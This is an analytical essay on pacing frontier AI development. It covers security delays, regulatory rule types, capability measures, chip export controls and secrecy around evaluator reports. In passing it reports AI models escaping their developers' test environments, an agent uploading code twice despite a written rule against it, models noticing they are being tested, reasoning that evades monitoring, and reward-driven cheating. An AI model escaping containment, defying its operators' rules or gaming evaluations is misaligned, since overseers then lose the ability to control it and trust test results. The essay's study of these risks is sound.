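A real delay could still have little to do with safety. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later training stages anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a deception that serious. This is a reasonable argument that Anthropic didn't lie outright. It is less convincing if Anthropic described a partly planned gap in generous terms, because employees might disagree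 about whether that was deceptive.

The prospectus is some evidence that Anthropic's delay was real. Misleading investors carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company rescheduled something. The filing also appeared before the original start date, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic invented the delay afterwards to explain a late model.

Embedded evaluators could check much more. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access". With the right records, they could see what the company's chips were doing in December and read its planning documents from October. But Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company may therefore withhold its training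 plans from evaluators for the same reason it guards those plans against theft.

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's incident than about its delays. Hugging Face reported the break-in, the security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, independently investigated the models' behaviour. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay Astra's release, but none of this evidence shows how long OpenAI's training runs were paused.

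### Theft, containment and alignment

Only the work to prevent theft can show whether protecting model weights slows development. The table groups the main measures, including those Anthropic took in the summer, by purpose.

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft | Tighter control over who and what can reach the weights | Restricted clusters, more than 18,000 security fixes, replacement of outside software |
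| Containment | Stronger isolation, less internet access, monitoring of tests and reinforcement learning | Most outgoing internet traffic cut off by default, automatic blocking of attempts to escape a test |
| Alignment | More training in honesty and safe behaviour, evidence of good behaviour before the largest run | Better training data and tasks, safety checks on new methods |

Some measures, such as cutting off outgoing traffic and fixing flaws in internal systems, help against both thieves and escaping models.

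OpenAI's delay is nevertheless weak evidence about whether preventing theft slows development. After its own models escaped, the company stopped reinforcement learning so it could strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and it held back the largest run partly to gather more evidence of alignment. It would have needed to do most of this even if nobody wanted to steal its models. Rodriguez writes that OpenAI paused to tighten its security, which here mostly means containing its own models.

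Anthropic's delay is better evidence, but nobody can simply divide the six weeks between security and alignment, because teams can work on both at the same time. If the security work required a six-week delay and the alignment work required four, dropping the security work would save two weeks and dropping the alignment work would save none. If both required six weeks, dropping either one alone would save no time.

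The prospectus suggests that protection against theft alone would have delayed the run by more than a month. Later runs may be delayed less because Anthropic can reuse the restricted clusters, but its researchers will have to work under the new restrictions every day.

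## When does a security rule become a limit on speed?

Anthropic chose to postpone its training run because it judged that its protection wasn't good enough, though no law required it to. A government that wanted to require the same of every developer would have to decide what happens to those whose protection falls short, and that decision largely determines whether the rule can slow development.

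### Four types of rule

A penalty rule imposes a duty, and perhaps a fine for breaking it, but does not stop the work. A release bar keeps a model off the market until the required protection is ready. A training bar stops the developer from building anything more capable until that protection is ready. A fixed wait makes the developer wait a set time, however good its protection is.

Suppose the law requires strong protection for any model that is dangerously good at hacking, and a company's model reaches that point in month 6. If the protection isn't ready until month 9, a ban on release or on training without it delays the company by three months. If the protection is ready in month 5, neither ban causes a delay, because the company already complies when the requirement first applies.

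| Rule | Protection ready in month 5 | Protection ready in month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty rule | No delay | No delay, but perhaps a fine |
| Release bar | No delay | Customers get the model three months late |
| Training bar | No delay | Work on more capable models stops for three months |
| 90-day wait before research use | Researchers get the model three months late | Researchers get the model three months late |

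Release bars and training bars therefore limit speed only while protection lags behind capability. That lag depends on how fast the models improve as well as how hard the company works at security. If the same company's models improved twice as fast, they would reach the threshold in month 3, and protection that arrived in month 9 would delay the company by six months instead of three. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled makes this a practical worry. AI can speed up some security work too, such as replacing outside software, which Claude is helping to do, but it can't speed up the construction of a secure building as much.

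A security requirement for training becomes a pause if no developer can meet it. The task force on security level five hopes that companies can reach that level by 2028 or 2029. If a law required that level for a model that arrived in January 2027, the developer would have to stop for at least a year. Legislators could vote for such a law because they feared theft or because they wanted a pause under a less controversial name.

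Rules that bar release affect development much less, because a company can still use the model internally. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count longer holds before release as pacing, and Anthropic's own figures show how far ahead an unreleased model can be. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A model that it had only internally in November scored 186.3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the data.

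### Rules that already exist

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 is weaker than any of the four types because it puts no duty on developers. It told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models (quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). An earlier draft allowed for up to 90 days of access, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive order promotes public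 private cooperation on AI innovation and security* (2026). A company that gives the government access while it is still finishing its model's filters may lose no time, while one that waits until the last moment could lose 30 days of sales but no research time.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a penalty rule. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. All covered developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there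 is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security and gives California no power to stop a release or a training run. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is little to a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model. Because the law holds each large developer to its own published promises, it also gives the developer a reason to promise less. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that the company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

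The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a bar. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. Signatories must name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and must protect the model's weights until they publish or delete them. They needn't do this for a model weaker than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

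Signatories to the code may develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable, so the code can in principle stop training. But the company makes that judgement first, and the European Commission's main powers under the Act are to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. These powers give the Commission strong control over sales in Europe but much less over a model that a company trains and uses only in California.

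OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets limits on both release and development. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate. The policy can take effect before anyone is sure that a model has reached the threshold. In August, OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

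Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model in training became as capable as one that required stricter security, Anthropic would pause the training until that security was in place. The company dropped its general promise to stop when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because its rivals had not matched it, and has since relied more on published goals and regular risk reports. The policy still has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* records that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading METR's report on the company, thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic's research continued. Crossing a threshold that doesn't require a pause may change what a company publishes without changing how fast it works.

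All of these thresholds except those based on training compute depend on tests. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much more often those with help succeed. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, has warned that such "if-then" commitments rely on accurate evaluations. Under a bar on training, a false alarm could hold up a harmless model for months, while a missed danger would let work continue with too little protection. Testers are more likely to miss a danger when a model can detect that it is being tested.

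### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would use all four types of rule and apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table draws on two summaries of his plan, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | Type of rule |
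|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model, use it internally or release it, and disclosure of serious incidents | Penalty rule |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control | Release bar and training bar if a regulator finds an unacceptable risk |
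| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's for outside assessors, along the lines of bank supervision | Penalty rule |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build later ones, except in safety work | Fixed wait, which an agency could extend |
| Pacing | Safety and security that improve in step with capability | Release bar and training bar above set thresholds |

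The federal law would set a minimum, so states could pass stricter rules. A company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness.

Regulators could block a model if testing showed that it posed an unacceptable risk. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) notes that, under the pacing principle, they could also stop a model above a threshold because its safeguards hadn't kept up, even if nobody had identified an immediate danger. This second power requires the developer to show that its protection is good enough, though a careful developer could still avoid any delay by having that protection ready in time.

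Amodei leaves the thresholds to a qualified government agency and suggests no values, so nobody can yet estimate how much delay the power to block would cause. Mowshowitz supports these rules but doubts they would have enough force. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if it wanted to.

The wait of 60 to 90 days, by contrast, would apply even to a company with perfect security. It therefore limits speed from the start, though the company could still sell the model and use it for safety research. Amodei wants the wait so that people have time to study each new model before it helps build its successor, in order to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

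The earlier calculation for Anthropic's six-week delay can also give a rough idea of how far each wait would set back later progress, if the 42 days are replaced with the length of that wait.

| How much the new model would speed up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 25% | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 50% | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
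| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

These delays are for a single model, and the wait would apply again at each large advance. If a model that made research 25% faster arrived every three months, a 90-day wait would delay research by about 72 days a year, or a fifth of the year's progress, while a 14-day wait would delay it by about 11 days. A three-month gap is plausible, since Anthropic's figures include new internal models from August, September and November. The total delay would also depend on what counts as "much more capable". A developer could improve its models in many small steps and never have to wait, unless the law compared each new model with the last one that had gone through the waiting period.

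Anthropic is trying out the 14-day version on itself. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Staff may use it for safety and security research as soon as Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. This is a change from February, when the company seems to have started using Mythos after about a day of checks. But Anthropic calls the trial an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

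Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research is about safety and which is about capability. The blog compares the trial to its author's written rules for his coding agents. One agent twice uploaded code despite a rule in capital letters against it. Even an honest company would find it hard to separate safety research from capability research. For example, research that makes a model follow long instructions more reliably could make it both safer and better at building the next model.

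### Altman and Brockman's "evolving limit"

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques, and as human abilities grew. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would look mainly at monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

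The requirement for safeguards, like Amodei's, sets a condition for training, so a developer that had the safeguards ready would lose no time. Under the evolving limit, a company with excellent security and alignment might still have to stop until the limit rose. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Better security could help to raise the limit, but no security team can settle the right level, which Altman and Brockman call a question for society.

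Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also rely on standards that the companies agree among themselves, whereas Amodei wants a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than either with a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, so better security would not lift the ban.

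### How can anyone measure speed?

To enforce any of these limits, a regulator has to measure how capable models are, and for a speed limit it may also have to measure how fast they are improving. Training compute was once the obvious measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in a December essay, covered by 凤凰网, why it no longer works well. Better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability, so a model can be much stronger than an older one that took more computation to train. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

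Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given model by three-quarters each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year. A cap of 10²⁶ would stop a company from building it this year but let another company build it next year. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in any single run, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research.

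This also weakens SB 53, whose duties for individual models apply only above 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

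OpenAI would rather measure how well a model predicts text, which it processes in small pieces called tokens. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The pretraining loss is the average over a large sample, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. If he is using natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, roughly as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.761, or a perplexity of about 2.1.

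Pachocki likes perplexity as a measure because it has stayed useful for years, while ordinary tests soon become too easy. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But he admits that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level. A limit on perplexity could slow the arrival of new dangers, but regulators still wouldn't know what those dangers would be.

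*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) mainly objects that pretraining loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Figures that 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) took from Kaplan's essay show that this effect is large. Pretraining losses are also comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
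|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A rule against training any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

Developers could also game the measure. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a company could make the number look worse while giving up almost nothing of value to customers. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z", and so would do badly at predicting ordinary text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, though worse than other ways of pacing.

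Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan accepts that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was in a test. Stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. This is one of OpenAI's reasons for wanting the limit.

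Whether AI seems to be speeding up depends on the measure. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in its models' capability scores. At Anthropic, as thezvi notes, someone who looks only at released models can argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. A regulator who relied on public products could therefore miss it, and a long ban on releases would make that more likely.

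Kaplan would combine pretraining loss with capability tests, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would have embedded evaluators check these measures. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90%. In one week in July, 6% of the computation Anthropic used for this work went to safety. These figures measure inputs to progress, and a company can automate much more of its research without speeding up to the same degree.

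A regulator could also limit the computation a company uses for all its research, instead of for one training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in this total explains much of the company's speed-up and that AI itself accounts for less than half, not the roughly 80% that METR guessed. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

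(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour stayed the same, halving research compute would slow progress by about 27%. The loss could be larger, because AI researchers need chips too, so cutting compute could also reduce labour. A cap on research compute would slow a company by the same amount however well it protected its weights.

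## Does better security make it easier to slow down?

A developer that slows down, whether by law or by choice, uses up some of its lead over the next developer. If it is nine months ahead, it can stop for about nine months before a rival that keeps working catches up. Someone who steals its best model could end that lead overnight, and the developer would then have to speed up or let the thief get ahead. This is why Paul Christiano wants companies to secure their weights and research secrets before they make further algorithmic progress.

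The argument assumes that a developer with a safe lead will use it to wait. If the developer is waiting as part of an agreement, others also need to be able to check that it is waiting, and the secrecy that protects its lead makes this harder.

### How much lead is security worth?

Suppose a developer is nine months ahead, with a 30% chance of a theft that erases the whole lead. On average it keeps

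0.7 × 9 = 6.3 months.

Stronger security cuts the chance of theft to 10%, but the work sets the developer back by c months. It then keeps 0.9 × (9 − c) months on average. If c is 2, that is also 6.3, so the security pays for itself as long as it costs less than two months of lead. In general, if security cuts the chance of theft from p to q, the most it can cost is

lead × (p − q) ÷ (1 − q).

Suppose theft would erase a developer's lead, and better security cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. Security then increases the developer's expected lead only if it causes a delay of less than 22% of the current lead, whatever the size of that lead. A developer that is only just ahead can therefore lose only a little time to security before the delay outweighs the protection.

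| Lead | Most that the security can cost |
|---|---|
| 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| 4 months | About 4 weeks |
| 9 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 2.7 months |

On these figures, a developer would need a lead of more than about six months to justify losing six weeks of it. Anthropic delayed its training run by at least six weeks, but that doesn't necessarily mean it lost six weeks of its lead. If the delay set back Anthropic's long-run progress by only two to three days, as the AI Futures Project's estimate suggests, a two-week lead would have been enough to justify it.

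The average lead can mislead anyone planning a pause. If security delays the developer by exactly two months, the developer's average lead is 6.3 months with or without it. The chance that the lead is long enough for a six-month pause is 70% without the security and 90% with it. For an eight-month pause, the chance is still 70% without the security but zero with it, because only seven months of lead remain.

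The calculation also assumes that a theft would erase the whole lead. A thief might instead get an old model, or get the weights without the methods needed to improve on them. If a theft erased only half the lead, the longest delay worth accepting for the security would fall from two months to just under one.

Rivals also make progress through their own research and through distillation, and securing model weights prevents neither. If the leader stopped and a rival began working twice as fast, a nine-month lead would last only four and a half months. If the leader slowed to half speed instead of stopping, the same lead could last 18 months, provided the rival worked no faster than the leader did before slowing.

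The chances of theft in the example are made up, and the secrecy of state hacking makes real ones hard to estimate.

### How far ahead are American developers?

Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months behind, which is one of the longer estimates of the gap. Most of the others compare open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

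Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures how long before the release of each major open-weight model's weights a closed model first matched its score on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his results up to December 2026. Epoch AI measures the gap with its own capability index. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated online analysis, uses 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

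| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Chinese and American developers | At most 6 to 12 months in most cases |
| Raschka | Open-weight and closed models, when the open-weight model comes out | About 2 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Scores on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
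| *How far behind are open models?* | Scores on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Part of the difference is timing, because Raschka's method measures each model when it is closest to the leader. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, but the gap had grown to 93 days. Raschka's figures also aren't limited to Chinese models, since the longest gap HeadTopics lists, 175 days, is for Amazon's Ergo.

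The gap is nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones, possibly because developers can prepare a model for questions that everyone can see.

The public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for 15 weeks before it released a version to the public. A rival that matched such a model 64 days after its release would be more than five months behind Anthropic's researchers. That gap is close to the bottom of Amodei's range. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so not all of those 15 weeks count towards the American lead.

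The gap may also be changing. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open-weight models would catch up in about 15 months. But Mozilla advocates for open models, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests the gap may instead be widening.

Six months seems a reasonable guess for someone planning a national pause, and the security in the example could then delay development by up to about 40 days. The blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is longer than Amodei does, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after reaching it. If he is right, a paused leader might lose its lead without falling far behind. An American company's lead over its closest domestic rival is usually shorter than the national lead,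 and better protection against Chinese spies doesn't lengthen it.

### Slowing rivals by restricting chips

Protecting weights can preserve a lead, and restricting a rival's computing power can lengthen it. The United States uses export controls to limit sales of its best AI chips to China, a form of security that slows rivals. The formula Tadepalli applied to Anthropic gives a rough estimate of the effect. If controls halved a Chinese developer's research compute and its staff stayed the same, its progress would slow by about 27%, and it would need more than 12 months to close a gap it could otherwise close in nine.

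A shortage of chips also makes stolen weights less useful. Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, lists 64 or more AI chips. A thief could smuggle that many, but would need far more to run thousands of copies for research.

Chinese companies can still get access to restricted chips despite these controls. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Kasanmascheff writes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, since 19 November, the Commerce Department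 has required licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China.

Three bills in Congress would go further. The table combines descriptions from The Business Times, Kasanmascheff and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

| Bill | Main requirement | Gap it is meant to close |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking for advanced chips | Smuggling |
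| AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced | At least 30 days' notice to Congress before the Commerce Department approves certain sales, so that Congress can block them | Sales that a president allows |
| MATCH Act | Permanent controls on chipmaking equipment, which allies would have 150 days to match | Chip production inside China |

The MATCH Act also covers repairs. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. Without that servicing, China would find it harder to keep using machines it already owns.

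None of the three bills, all of which Amodei supports, was law in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval negotiators needed to include them in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers by mid-November but hadn't endorsed them.

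Chip controls improve security while hardly slowing American AI developers. Companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment bear most of the cost. Eastland reports that Nvidia still took in $2.4 billion from selling its weaker chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, and that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. AI developers might get more chips if Nvidia can't sell them elsewhere. But they could suffer if chip tracking delayed deliveries or failed in use, and the Semiconductor Industry Association warns that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

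That warning appears in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects chip controls to have the same effect. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

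Huawei's growth shows that China is replacing some American chips, but not whether Chinese developers have more computing power than they would have had without the controls. Even if the former congressman is right, controls might slow Chinese developers for several years before leaving them with a stronger domestic supplier. Someone could accept that tradeoff if they expect the most dangerous models to arrive within those years, but probably shouldn't if they expect them in the 2040s.

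### Would a longer lead be used for waiting?

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want the United States to extend its lead over China. They argue that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in international negotiations. If automated research became too dangerous, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. A company could do this for longer without losing its lead if its nearest foreign rival were a year behind instead of three months.

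A common reply is that trying to extend a lead provokes other countries to race. A country that sees another trying to keep it behind has reason to spend more on AI and to steal more. It may also distrust an offer to slow down together, because the agreement could keep it in second place.

The lead-time model can test the part of this reply about theft. With a nine-month lead and a 10% chance of theft, a developer keeps an average lead of 8.1 months. If chip controls stretched the lead to 12.3 months, as in the earlier example, the chance of theft would have to rise to about 34% to cancel the gain. That is a big increase, but it could happen if a government made the theft a priority. The rival could also cancel the gain by spending more to speed up its own research.

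Better security may also make the leading developer less cautious. One reason not to build a dangerous model is that someone might steal it. Good protection removes that reason, but the developer could still lose control of the model. Rules that make security the only condition for further training have this effect by design, since they allow a developer that meets the condition to continue.

The evidence is thin. Anthropic tightened its security in 2026 and also delayed a training run, but its progress sped up that year. This doesn't show whether the company would have been more or less cautious with weaker security.

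Before the delay, Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. It argued that a halt by one company would change who leads but achieve nothing wider. It has since delayed one run by six weeks without such proof, but that is far short of a general slowdown. For anything longer, Anthropic and its rivals would want to know what each other were doing.

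### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's investigation of Anthropic in 2026 is the best example so far of how secrecy gets in the way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and figures on the efficiency of its methods, and METR interviewed about 15 key staff. In return, Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether a conclusion depended on that material.

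METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. In the version published on 5 November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including METR's analysis of what might limit further progress. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

The part that remained was still valuable. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It saw no convincing sign that shortages of data, chips or new ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, though its view had changed several times during the work. It gave little weight to an informal poll in which some staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

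METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Without METR's access, outsiders would have had only the public report to go on.

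Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, publishing them would undermine pacing, since every company that used them would speed up.

Fist and colleagues are less worried about disclosure. They think the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most industry-level facts about how AI improves, so publishing them would hardly change anyone's position. They would still keep some of the latest breakthroughs from the public and show some sensitive information only to the US government. Their argument suggests that Anthropic could have published more, but it doesn't cover the newest methods, which may well be what Anthropic removed.

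The conflict is more severe for some safety checks than for others. Earlier in 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. A company can often describe how it supervises its agents without helping a competitor build a better model. Explaining why research has sped up without revealing the methods responsible is much harder, so secrecy is a bigger obstacle to checking pace than to checking many other promises.

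Full access wouldn't resolve every uncertainty either. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so if Anthropic had promised to stay below 1.5 times, METR could not have said with confidence whether the company had kept its promise.

One possible compromise is to let a few trusted people see everything. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Embedded evaluators could do similar work continuously if companies gave them full access. But each outsider who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and they later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

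Outsiders can also improve a company's security. In separate three-week exercises, METR staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents and found new weaknesses in both. Redwood Research helped with the OpenAI exercise. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw may prevent more theft than the extra access makes possible, especially if evaluators can read sensitive files only on the company's machines.

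### What verification technology could check

A foreign government may not accept evaluators whom an American company trusts. Fist and colleagues therefore want faster development of verification technology, which would help parties that distrust each other confirm that both are keeping an agreement.

If two countries agreed to limit the compute they use for training, each would need to know how many AI chips the other had, where they were and what they were being used for. The location tracking in the Chip Security Act could help with the first two. Senator Elizabeth Warren describes it as tagging every chip that leaves the United States to show which country it goes to. But location tracking would not show whether a chip is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

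Confidential computing, the technique for hiding weights inside a chip, might make a slowdown easier to verify. The protected part of the chip could in principle sign a record of which approved program it ran and for how long, without revealing the weights or data. An inspector could then add up the records and compare the total with the agreed limit. This would work only if both sides trusted the chip, and a Chinese inspector might suspect an American manufacturer of building in a way to falsify the records.

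As methods improve, developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so even with perfect compute records, the two countries would have to keep lowering the limit or find some way to inspect research as well.

Another problem is that the records wouldn't include smuggled chips with disabled trackers or chips that never had trackers. Congress can require tracking on chips that American companies sell, but an agreement with China would also have to cover the hundreds of thousands that Huawei produces each year, and the inspectors would need China's consent to check those.

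## How does competition affect which rules developers accept?

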